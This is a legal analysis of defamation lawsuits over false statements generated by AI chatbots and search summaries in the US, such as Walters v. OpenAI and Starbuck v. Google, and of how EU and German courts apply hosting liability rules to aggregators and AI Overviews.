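The first defamation suits have decided very little so far. By June 2026, claimants had filed nine libel claims over AI output in American courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Only one has ended in a judgment, which OpenAI won. In two others, judges refused to dismiss claims against Google at the outset. Most of the rest have settled, gone to arbitration or not yet produced a ruling on libel. Almost all the claims concern words that the defendant's own model wrote, so they are more relevant to AI summaries than to portals that carry a supplier's article unchanged.

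### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT answered that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the case, and nobody in it had accused him of anything. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) explains that ChatGPT had made up a complaint and summarised it.

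Walters sued in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl could not have understood the output as defamatory, that showing it to him was not publication, and that Walters was a public figure who could not prove actual malice. The court refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. After the parties exchanged evidence, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial, and Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025.

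Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about mistakes. He also knew that the version he was using had a cutoff date before the lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that he worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

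Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading". That testimony also defeated his case on actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure.

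Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. According to the ABA Journal, he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

The judgment is a weak precedent because Walters's evidence was poor. The only person known to have read the statement didn't believe it, and Walters had no expert witness and showed no loss. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, draws only limited lessons from the case for that reason. Goldman also points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard by which a court would judge it, so a smaller developer might do worse. Walters's lawyer said he was considering his options, but no appeal has been reported.

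### Starbuck v. Meta and Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, before any ruling, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that the exact terms are secret.

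He sued Google in Delaware two months later over 22 statements that its AI products had allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault, and had shot a man in the leg. Two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not contend that any of the statements were true.

Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when he posted on X about falsehoods from Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini chatbot, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee wrote to him that day, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, suggests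 that Google could be liable for what Bard wrote, but Starbuck is suing only over the 22 later statements. The Bard episode is relevant as evidence that Google knew of the problem.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified the readers, had no facts to support actual malice and had not alleged damage as the law of his home state, Tennessee, requires. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Delaware sets an especially low bar at this stage, because a claim survives if success is "reasonably conceivable", whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

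The weakest part of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly claim its AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its admissions. Adams answered that the admissions might be true, and that she could not assume otherwise before the parties had exchanged evidence. That is a fair application of the Delaware rule, but chatbots do not ordinarily have access to records of their conversations with other users, so the model may well have invented the figure too. Starbuck will need Google's logs to prove how many people saw the statements about him.

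### Keene v. Google

James Keene went to prison for drug dealing in the 1990s and helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer, as dramatised in the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The software seems to have confused him with Larry Hall, the prisoner he informed on.

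He complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. According to Keene, Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI.

Keene's lawsuit against Google moved from an Illinois state court to the federal court in Chicago in September 2025. Google argued that an ordinary user would not take an AI Overview as a statement of fact, because a notice warns that AI may make mistakes. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the AI lawsuit news site Bot Mutiny, explains that Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and that he could not yet settle the factual dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

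In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Other overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. These exaggerations are a weaker basis for a claim than the statement about a life sentence, because a court may decide that they do little further harm to the reputation of a man with a drug conviction.

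The complaint lists two different amounts for damages: at least $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000" later, which would be a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant as commas. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

### Battle, Wolf River and MacIsaac

Three other cases have not produced a ruling on libel. Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft in July 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, one of the "Portland Seven", who had tried to join the Taliban. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* reports that he wanted money and the removal of the false information from Bing. As in the earlier example, where a portal's model attributes her partner's conviction to the dentist, the facts were true but concerned two different people.

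In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold without considering whether the AI output was libellous. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and the terms of service required arbitration of any claim about the company's services. He accepted the latest version of the terms in October 2023, three months after he sued, by clicking a button labelled "Next". That click probably made no difference, because the 2022 version contained the same clause. No result of the arbitration has been reported.

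Battle represented himself and did not engage with Microsoft's main arguments, so a claimant with a lawyer might persuade another judge that a libel is unrelated to the claimant's account. If the ruling is right, though, a search engine can keep some libel claims out of open court because the person it describes is also a customer. A news portal with similar terms could try the same argument against anyone who has an account with it.

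Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, a repost of one of Volokh's articles, the company alleges that an AI Overview falsely claimed the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the linked pages contained that claim. Wolf River says it lost contracts as a result. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, an index of Volokh's posts, Google moved the case to federal court but had missed a deadline, and a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. No ruling on the libel claim has been reported.

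In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender and led a First Nation to cancel his concert in December 2025. That case has not produced a reported judgment either, and Canadian courts would not apply Section 230 or the American actual malice rule.

### Grybniak's claims against Google and X

Two suits by Sergii Grybniak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, come closest to ordinary republishing because the AI summaries he complains about drew on real documents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of selling tokens without registering them and of misleading investors. A federal judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty.

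Grok, the chatbot made by X's affiliate xAI, allegedly stated that, according to the SEC and "a federal court ruling," Grybniak had committed securities fraud. Volokh comments that the reference to the SEC seems quite true but the one to a court ruling seems wrong. Google's AI allegedly made a similar mistake. Grybniak says both companies' products repeated the error after he pointed it out.

Newspapers also sometimes report allegations as findings, and courts have long compared such stories with the documents behind them. Google and X could argue that their summaries were substantially true, because the settlement included injunctions under securities law provisions that cover misleading statements to investors. Grybniak answers that those provisions require only negligence, so the settlement does not show that he intended to deceive anyone. The outcome may depend on how much more a court's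 finding of fraud would lower a reader's opinion of him than a regulator's accusation would.

### Did anyone believe it?

Publication to someone other than the claimant is easy to prove against a newspaper, which prints the same words for every reader. A chatbot may write a false sentence once, for one user, and that user is often the claimant checking what it says about him. In response to Starbuck's suit, Google's spokesman pointed out that a creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading.

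Someone other than Walters, Riehl, read the statement about him, but Riehl did not believe it, and Judge Cason treated that as enough to defeat the claim. Judge Adams disagreed, at least under Delaware law, which requires a claimant to show only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. Starbuck described two people who had approached him about the claims, one of whom seemed to believe that Starbuck had been at the Capitol. He did not name them, and Adams warned that it could be difficult to prove later who had received the statements.

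Keene's amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Wolf River may be in the strongest position, since a customer who cancels a contract because of an AI Overview has read it and believed it.

### Disclaimers

OpenAI won partly because of its warnings, but also because Riehl had seen them, knew from experience that they were justified and had his own reasons to doubt the answer. Someone who types a contractor's name into a search engine might have none of that knowledge. Mealey's reported in January 2026 that Google had argued in its Keene brief that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews convey facts. That argument is awkward for Google because it puts the overviews above its other search results so that people will read them.

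Neither of the judges who allowed the claims against Google to proceed has rejected the disclaimer defence. Adams refused to consider the wording of Google's notices because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and she could not tell which users had seen them. Durkin also left the question open. These rulings therefore differ from Walters largely in timing, because Cason ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. Google can still try to prove that its warning was visible beside each false statement, and a jury could decide that a small warning about mistakes did not stop people from believing a specific accusation of murder.

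Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. In a post listed by Reason, Volokh, who makes the same argument about rumours, quotes a warning that false answers may become more dangerous as models become more accurate, because people start to trust them. That seems right, so Cason's reasoning may become less persuasive as the products improve. Users had good reason to expect nonsense from ChatGPT in 2023, but someone who has received hundreds of correct answers from a newer model has less reason to check the next one.

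If a general disclaimer were enough to defeat a claim, few of these suits could succeed, whatever the harm. Goldman says the whole category of litigation would then be moot.

### Complaints as evidence of fault

Since Walters never told OpenAI about the false statement, he could not show that anyone there knew of it. Starbuck, Keene and Grybniak all say they complained and the false statements continued. Volokh argued in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that this might be enough for actual malice, provided that the company's staff knew about the false statements, since the model's "knowledge" is irrelevant.

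Plaintiffs may still find it hard to show that this knowledge reached the people responsible for the output. Google objected that Starbuck's letters went to lawyers, not to the engineers who work on its AI. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, since managing an AI product is "certainly a team effort". She left open how the rule should work when no employee wrote or approved the words.

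A complaint about one false statement is also limited evidence that a company knew about another. If Starbuck's letters complained of an invented accusation of rape, they did not give Google notice that its model would later invent a shooting. Adams thought the letters might cover the same allegations as the lawsuit, but neither side had shown them to her. Even if the letters covered different allegations, Google knew that its products kept generating false criminal accusations against one named man. It could arguably have blocked answers about him until it found the cause. A jury might reasonably find that doing nothing was reckless, but it would first need evidence of what Google tried and whether a block was practical.

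Keene may have stronger evidence on this point. He complained about a specific falsehood, the life sentence, and says that Google admitted the error and that the same falsehood reappeared a year later. If he can prove this, Google will have to explain why it did not check for a mistake it had already acknowledged.

None of the courts has yet decided a claim by a private person, who would usually need to prove only negligence. Wolf River's suit could be the first, if the Minnesota court treats the company as a private business, but Wolf River would still need the kind of evidence Walters lacked, showing how a reasonable search company tests and corrects its summaries.

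### What did the claimants lose?

The harm Starbuck claimed was mainly emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family after the murder of the political commentator Charlie Kirk. Google argued that Tennessee law requires proof of actual injury to reputation. Adams held that Tennessee also accepts emotional distress as damage, so the claim could proceed under either state's law. She did not decide whether Google's AI caused the distress, which may be hard to separate from distress caused by the threats Starbuck already received as a political activist.

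A lost contract is much better evidence of harm, because a customer can testify that he read an AI Overview and cancelled, and the contract has a price. A cancelled concert is similar. If courts start to award substantial damages, businesses and performers may recover more easily than politicians, even though politicians have brought more attention to the issue. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation against the maker of an AI chatbot, according to PPC Land, which cites The Wall Street Journal. None of the cases described here has produced an award since.

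### Has any court ruled on Section 230?

No court has yet decided in a defamation case whether Section 230 protects AI output. In Walters, Section 230 was not among OpenAI's reported arguments for dismissal or Cason's grounds for judgment. Google did not raise it in its Starbuck motion, and the company's reported arguments in Keene were about disclaimers. The Maryland judge in Battle considered only arbitration, and the federal judge in Wolf River considered only which court should hear the case. The closest ruling is Judge Seeborg's in Bouck, which concerned Meta's advertising tools, not defamation.

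The companies may have avoided the defence for tactical reasons. OpenAI could win without it, and a ruling that Section 230 does not cover a model's own words would encourage more lawsuits. They may also doubt that it would work, as Volokh and law professor Jane Bambauer do in *Can AI Libel You?*, a recorded discussion of the Starbuck case. Google left the argument out of its first motion but could still raise it in the Delaware case.

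Grybniak's suits would be the most useful test of immunity. The SEC made the accusation of fraud, so Google and X could argue that this part of the summary was someone else's information. But their models seem to have added the claim that a court had confirmed the accusation, so they would probably lose protection for that claim under the material contribution test. Starbuck, by contrast, alleges that Google's AI invented both the accusations and their sources, which would leave Google with no other provider to attribute them to.

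Section 230 does not apply in Europe, and PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a court there has ruled against Google.

### What the cases mean for republished articles

These rulings apply most directly to a portal that adds its own AI headline or generates an answer. They apply only indirectly to a portal that hosts, ranks or syndicates a supplier's machine-written article, because in the United States it would normally rely on Section 230 before a court considered readers, disclaimers or fault. The clearest example of such republication is still Dave Fanning's case in Ireland, in which MSN carried another company's article.

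If the portal has no immunity, it could be worse off than Google or OpenAI on several of these points. It shows everyone the same article, so a claimant need not reconstruct a private conversation. Adams cited an appeals court's remark that publication is presumed when an article appears in a periodical with a readership. Readers see what looks like finished news, perhaps with no warning about AI. A portal would also have difficulty explaining why it ignored a complaint, because the complaint identifies a fixed page it can take down, whereas Google has to stop a model from writing the same falsehood again in new words.

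Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, considers what happens when a journalist copies a chatbot's libel into an article. He thinks the defamed person would have a slim chance against the chatbot's maker, at least if Cason was right, and a better one against the newspaper. He approves of this result because it encourages developers to reduce errors and journalists to check chatbot output.

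If Riehl had believed ChatGPT's accusation against Walters and published it, Walters could have sued Riehl's publication for choosing to print it unchecked. If a portal had then syndicated the article word for word, Section 230 would probably have protected the portal, even after Walters complained. Of OpenAI, the publication and the portal, only the publication would have faced a serious risk of liability, so Walters's chance of compensation would have depended on whether it could pay.

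## Does the EU hosting exemption cover an aggregator of AI-written articles?

The hosting exemption protects a social network that stores a user's copy of a machine-written article much better than it protects a portal that chooses and pays its supplier. After two rulings in the summer of 2026, a portal with an arrangement like MSN's licence with BNN Breaking would probably lose the exemption. A feed that gathers articles from the open web is harder to classify, partly because the websites it copies may never have asked it to store anything.

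The exemption applies the same way whether a person or a model wrote the article. Courts look at how the service handled the text, so most of the relevant cases are about trade marks, music videos and police checkpoints.

### What Article 6 requires

The exemption is now in Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which copied it almost unchanged from Article 14 of the 2000 e-commerce directive. It covers information that a host stores "at the request of" a recipient of its service. A recipient is anyone who uses the service, including a company that uses it to reach readers. A news site that uploads a court report to a social network has plainly made such a request, but it is not obvious that a site has requested anything when a crawler copies its pages.

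The host must also have no actual knowledge of the illegal content. If the claim is for damages, as most libel claims are, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in L'Oréal v eBay (2011) that a host counts as aware if a diligent business would have recognised the illegality from what the host knew. Under recital 22 in the Act's preamble, knowing in general that a service sometimes carries illegal content is not enough. A portal therefore does not lose the exemption just because its managers know that AI makes mistakes.

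Once a host learns of illegal content, Article 6 requires it to act promptly but sets no deadline in hours.

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act does not protect a host if the supplier of the content acts under the host's authority or control. The Act's example is a marketplace that fixes its traders' prices. By analogy, a portal that sets a supplier's topics and daily quotas may control that supplier, while one that only rejects unsuitable articles probably does not.

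Courts can still order an immune host to end or prevent an infringement. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to take down a defamatory post and others like it. The CJEU allowed national courts to order the removal of identical posts, and of posts that convey essentially the same message, provided the host can find them without making its own legal assessment. This could help against machine-written articles, because software can reword one accusation for a dozen websites.

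### Voluntary checks, monitoring and complaints

Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. The rule addresses the problem Prodigy faced in 1995. It protects only checks for illegal content, so a portal that reviews articles for style or popularity cannot rely on it.

Article 8 bars governments and courts from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. No member state could therefore require a social network to check every article for libel before displaying it.

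Article 16 requires every host to give people an electronic way to report illegal content. A report should include the content's exact location and explain why it is illegal. A report gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

That condition is difficult for victims of libel, because a false accusation usually looks no different from a true one. Suppose the false court report concerns a dentist in Cork rather than Ohio. If she tells the host only that the story is false, the host can reasonably reply that it cannot tell whether she is right. If she attaches the court record showing that the jury convicted her partner, the host has to act or risk losing the exemption. Dave Fanning's complaint about MSN was even easier to assess, because the page showed the wrong man's photo.

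### The active role test

A host also loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. The CJEU took this test from recital 42 of the 2000 directive, which limited the exemptions to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature". In L'Oréal, Advocate General Jääskinen advised the judges that the recital was written for companies that transmit data, not for hosts. Its reference to information that is "transmitted or temporarily stored" supports his view. The judges applied the recital to hosts anyway, and recital 18 of the Digital Services Act now applies the test to all intermediaries.

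In Google France (2010), Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners complained that advertisers had bought their brand names as search keywords. The CJEU held that Google did not lose the exemption merely by charging for the service, setting its terms or matching keywords to searches, but that any role it played in drafting the advertisements or choosing the keywords would be relevant. In L'Oréal, the court similarly held that eBay could store sellers' offers and take a commission without losing the exemption, but lost it for offers that it promoted or whose presentation it helped to improve.

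Papasavvas (2014) is the older case with facts closest to those of a news portal. Sotiris Papasavvas sued a Cypriot newspaper company for defamation over articles on its websites. The CJEU held that a publisher that puts its newspaper online in principle knows what it posts and controls it, so it is not an intermediary. A portal whose editors pick each article is in much the same position, but one that receives thousands of articles from outside suppliers and reads none of them differs at least in not knowing what it posts.

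Recital 18 also rules out the exemption for information that the provider itself supplies, including information "developed under the editorial responsibility of that provider". The exemption would not normally cover a headline that the portal's own model writes, a problem that German courts have already faced. It is less clear that the recital rules out the exemption for a finished article that the portal only selected, because selecting an article is not the same as developing it.

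YouTube and Cyando (2021) was more favourable to platforms. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded without permission. The CJEU held that YouTube did not acquire specific knowledge of illegal videos just because its software indexed videos and recommended them according to users' preferences. It also held that using technology to detect infringements did not give YouTube an active role. Recital 22 of the Digital Services Act repeats the point about recommendations, and for five years it seemed safe to assume that automated ranking did not endanger the exemption.

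### Coyote System and AGCOM

Coyote System, which runs a French driving app whose users report hazards and police checks, challenged a French rule that allowed the authorities to stop such apps from relaying the location of certain checks. The CJEU decided the case in June 2026 as a Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), the judges treated knowledge and control as separate grounds for losing the hosting exemption. A service that controls information loses the exemption even if software handles everything and nobody there knows what the information is.

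An algorithm can give an operator control over the content it hosts. Categorising and indexing content does not remove the hosting exemption, but the operator loses it if the algorithm determines, in the operator's interest, "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" the content appears. An operator that loses the exemption this way also loses its protection against general monitoring duties.

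Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Church (2026), in *EU*, a post for the law firm Linklaters, concludes that any automatic recommender or moderation system may now end the exemption. *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, argues that simple recommendations based on users' preferences do not end it, because the judges cited YouTube and Cyando without overruling it. The EFF points out that Coyote merged its users' reports into what the Advocate General called a new "information layer", and that this unusual service may explain the result.

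The narrow reading is weak because the passage on recommendations in YouTube and Cyando was about knowledge. It did not settle whether a recommender gives a platform control, which was the ground that mattered in Coyote. Requiring the algorithm to serve the operator's interest may not exclude many services either, since a feed that shows people what they like also keeps them looking at advertisements. Even so, national judges may hesitate to remove the exemption from every large social network based on a case about a driving app.

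Coyote was argued under the 2000 directive, so a platform can also argue that the ruling does not apply to the Digital Services Act. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) bases this doubt on a 2025 judgment against the fashion retailer Zalando, in which a lower EU court refused to use the directive's concept of an intermediary to interpret the Act. But Zalando was contesting its designation as a very large platform with extra duties, and the court did not decide whether it was immune from liability. The phrase "knowledge of, or control over" in recital 18 of the Act is a better guide, and it points towards the same result as Coyote. The EFF, which strongly opposes the ruling, also thinks the judges would probably have decided the same way under the Act.

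The July ruling arose from a decision by AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, to fine Google €750,000 and order it to remove 630 YouTube videos that promoted gambling. The channels belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. Before admitting a channel, Google reviews its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. The judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a post on a German law firm's website, holds that a platform that shares revenue and carries out such a review cannot rely on the exemption. This applies whether people or software do the review, and even if its purpose is to enforce the platform's own rules.

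The judges distinguished this review from the standard checks that YouTube applies to every upload, and from cases where a platform learns of illegal content by chance or from a complaint, none of which ends the exemption. The EFF objects that the Court appears to infer specific knowledge of illegal content from a check on eligibility. That criticism is fair in general, but the inference was a small one here because anyone who looked at the channel would have seen that it was devoted to gambling.

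### An open platform, a crawler and a portal

A user who posts the false report about the Cork dentist on a social network has asked the network to store it. The network is immune unless it receives a sufficiently clear complaint and fails to remove the post promptly. Coyote adds a risk if the network's algorithm pushed the post into other people's feeds, but the ruling poses little risk to a network that shows posts in date order or only in response to searches.

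The operator of a feed that crawls the web must first show that the supplier asked it to store the article. A supplier that registers with the service and submits its articles has arguably done so, but one that merely failed to block the crawler is much harder to describe as the feed's customer. The operator must then address Coyote, because the purpose of a news feed is to select and order the stories people see. An operator that lists every matching article by date could describe that as indexing. Google could not easily say the same of Discover, which shows each user a few selected stories.

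A portal that contracts with chosen suppliers has the weakest claim to the exemption. BNN was arguably not a recipient of Microsoft's service, since Microsoft was licensing BNN's articles, much as a newspaper buys agency copy. Even if BNN was a recipient, Microsoft shared advertising revenue with it, as Google did with its YouTube partners. If the evidence showed that Microsoft also examined BNN's output before or during the licence, the AGCOM ruling would apply almost exactly.

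Microsoft could reply that a review of BNN would have revealed only a general news site. The gambling channels were illegal because of their theme, whereas a sample of BNN's articles could not have shown that a later one would feature the wrong broadcaster. This distinction is sensible, but the Court's formal answer to the Italian judges does not include it. If Microsoft says instead that it never reviewed BNN's articles, Fanning can rely on Coyote, because either a person chose the story for the default homepage of the Edge browser in Ireland, and so knew about it, or Microsoft's software decided its priority.

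The argument about the Digital Services Act would not help Microsoft. BNN's story appeared in October 2023, four months before the Act applied to most services, so the case depends on the 2000 e-Commerce Directive, which both rulings interpret.

Some facts about an aggregator matter much more than others:

| Fact | Likely effect on the exemption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Money changes hands | None by itself | Google France, L'Oréal |
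| The aggregator shares revenue and reviews the supplier's content | Lost for that supplier | AGCOM |
| It has a right to remove articles | None by itself, since every host can remove content | Article 6 |
| It improves or promotes particular items | Lost for those items | L'Oréal |
| Staff read and choose articles before publication | Lost | Papasavvas, by analogy |
| Software scans for illegal content | None | Article 7, YouTube and Cyando |
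| Software sets the order in the aggregator's own interest | Lost | Coyote |

If a portal never uses its contractual right to edit articles, that right alone is weak evidence of what its staff knew. Records of what reviewers opened and how the software ranked the story would be better evidence.

Unlike EU law, American law would protect the portal, as it protected AOL in Blumenthal v. Drudge. In Europe, promoting Drudge's column would probably have ended AOL's exemption. Ignoring a precise complaint would also have ended it, whereas Zeran protects an American service that ignores one. The two systems differ much less for an open platform that removes libels when people report them, which would usually be immune under both.

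### Data protection claims after Russmedia

A host that keeps the exemption can still face a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces* reports that Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

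Removing an advertisement within an hour would normally be enough under the hosting exemption, but the CJEU (2025) held in December that it was not enough under the GDPR. Because Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in its users' advertisements, it had to identify those containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against copying. Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties, because the 2000 directive did not apply to data protection questions. The Digital Services Act likewise leaves the protection of personal data to the GDPR.

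The ruling concerned a marketplace, and the Swiss law firm VISCHER thinks in *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) that people who see the ruling as the end of removal on notice have misunderstood it. Church considers it unclear whether the same duties apply to other user content. But Russmedia's terms allowed it to reuse and pass on the advertisements, which helped to show that it was using the data for its own purposes. A news portal with a licence to republish articles has similar rights.

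Other features fit less well. Sensitive data includes information about a person's health, religion, politics or sex life, so a false story about a sexual offence might qualify, but one about insurance fraud would not. Accusations of crime come under Article 10 of the GDPR, which also restricts their use. In a June 2026 case included in the ACA-Europe digest, the CJEU applied Article 10 to a record that a Bulgarian police officer was a suspect, although nobody had established that he had committed the offence.

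Consent is also a poor test for news, because hardly anyone consents to a report accusing them of a crime. The GDPR therefore lets member states exempt journalism from many of its rules. But in Google Spain (2014), the CJEU doubted that a search engine could use the journalism exemption even where the original publisher could. Search engines are protected in a different way. Under GC and Others v CNIL (2019), they have to assess links to sensitive data only after the person concerned complains. The operator of a feed that crawls the web could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

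A portal that chooses its suppliers would more naturally rely on the exemption for journalism. That would be awkward in a case like Fanning's, because the portal would be claiming to do journalism to defeat the data protection claim and to be a passive host to defeat the libel claim.

### When the exemption is lost

A platform that loses the exemption is subject to national defamation law, which differs between member states. Church gives the example of a defamatory social media post, where liability would depend on whether national law treats the platform as a publisher. Matheson adds that the platform could still contest fault and causation.

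The United Kingdom still has its own version of the 2000 directive and has not adopted the Digital Services Act. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026), in *The hosting defence*, an article for the law firm RPC, explain that CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, but judges may take them into account. They think a British judge could find Coyote and AGCOM persuasive or decide that the CJEU was wrong.

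In Ireland, Microsoft could still plead innocent publication. If its staff chose the Fanning story, that choice would count against it under both the exemption and the Irish defence. If its software chose the story, the ranking might amount to control under Coyote and end the exemption, but Microsoft could still argue under Irish law that it only operated a system. The court would then ask what Microsoft had checked before it put BNN's articles on its homepage.

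## How have German courts treated text that a platform's software assembles?

German courts have mostly treated text that a platform's software assembles as the platform's own, which puts it outside the hosting exemption. In the fullest ruling, in May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false accusations that had appeared in its AI Overviews about two publishers. Four days later a Berlin court described the same feature as a new format for search results.

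Most of the claimants asked for an injunction, an order to stop. In Germany that is easier to win than damages, because the claimant does not have to show that the defendant was careless. Mark Walters failed to show carelessness in his American suit against OpenAI. The parties usually argue about whether the defendant is a direct or an indirect "disturber" (Störer). A direct disturber causes the harm itself, while an indirect disturber contributes to harm that somebody else causes. An online service that is an indirect disturber normally has to act only after a complaint. A service also becomes directly responsible for other people's content if it adopts that content, meaning that a reasonable user would think the service had accepted responsibility for it.

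### Search suggestions and company records

In May 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics discovered that when anyone typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either. Google's software chose its suggestions partly by counting what other users had typed. The courts in Cologne rejected his claim because they thought the suggestions meant only that others had searched for those words or that the words appeared on linked pages.

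The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest civil court, overturned that decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to reflect some real connection, so these suggestions linked the man to Scientology and fraud. Because Google's program, rather than a third party, had joined the words, the suggestions were Google's own content, and the German statute that then contained the hosting exemption did not protect Google.

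However, the BGH limited Google's liability for false suggestions. Google was entitled to build the software, and a damaging combination could arise only through what users typed. Google could be at fault only for failing to take precautions, and in principle it had to act only once it knew of a violation. After a complaint, it also had to prevent similar violations in future. A platform could therefore lose the hosting exemption and still benefit from a form of notice-based liability.

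In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ruled on a case about a business information service whose software, like a news aggregator's, worked from published documents. The software extracted data from announcements that companies are legally required to publish, and the service's portal falsely reported that one company had no assets. According to *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024*, a digest of German legal news, the court held the service directly responsible. The service could not argue that it had no part in an automatic process, because it had deliberately used "an incorrectly programmed AI". That phrase presumably means that the service chose to use the software, not that it knew about the fault. Unlike Google's suggestions, the error did not come from what users had typed.

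### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

LG München I (2026) is a judgment from one of Munich's regional courts (Landgerichte, or LG). The claimants were a publishing house, which sells the titles of its 12 imprints through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The judgment describes what happened when somebody searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

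On 20 January 2026 the overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It alleged that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid being traced. It also linked them to two other companies. A second overview six days later added that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many could not remember.

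Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the two companies, and Google offered no evidence of one.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, also by e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the same search still produced much the same overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

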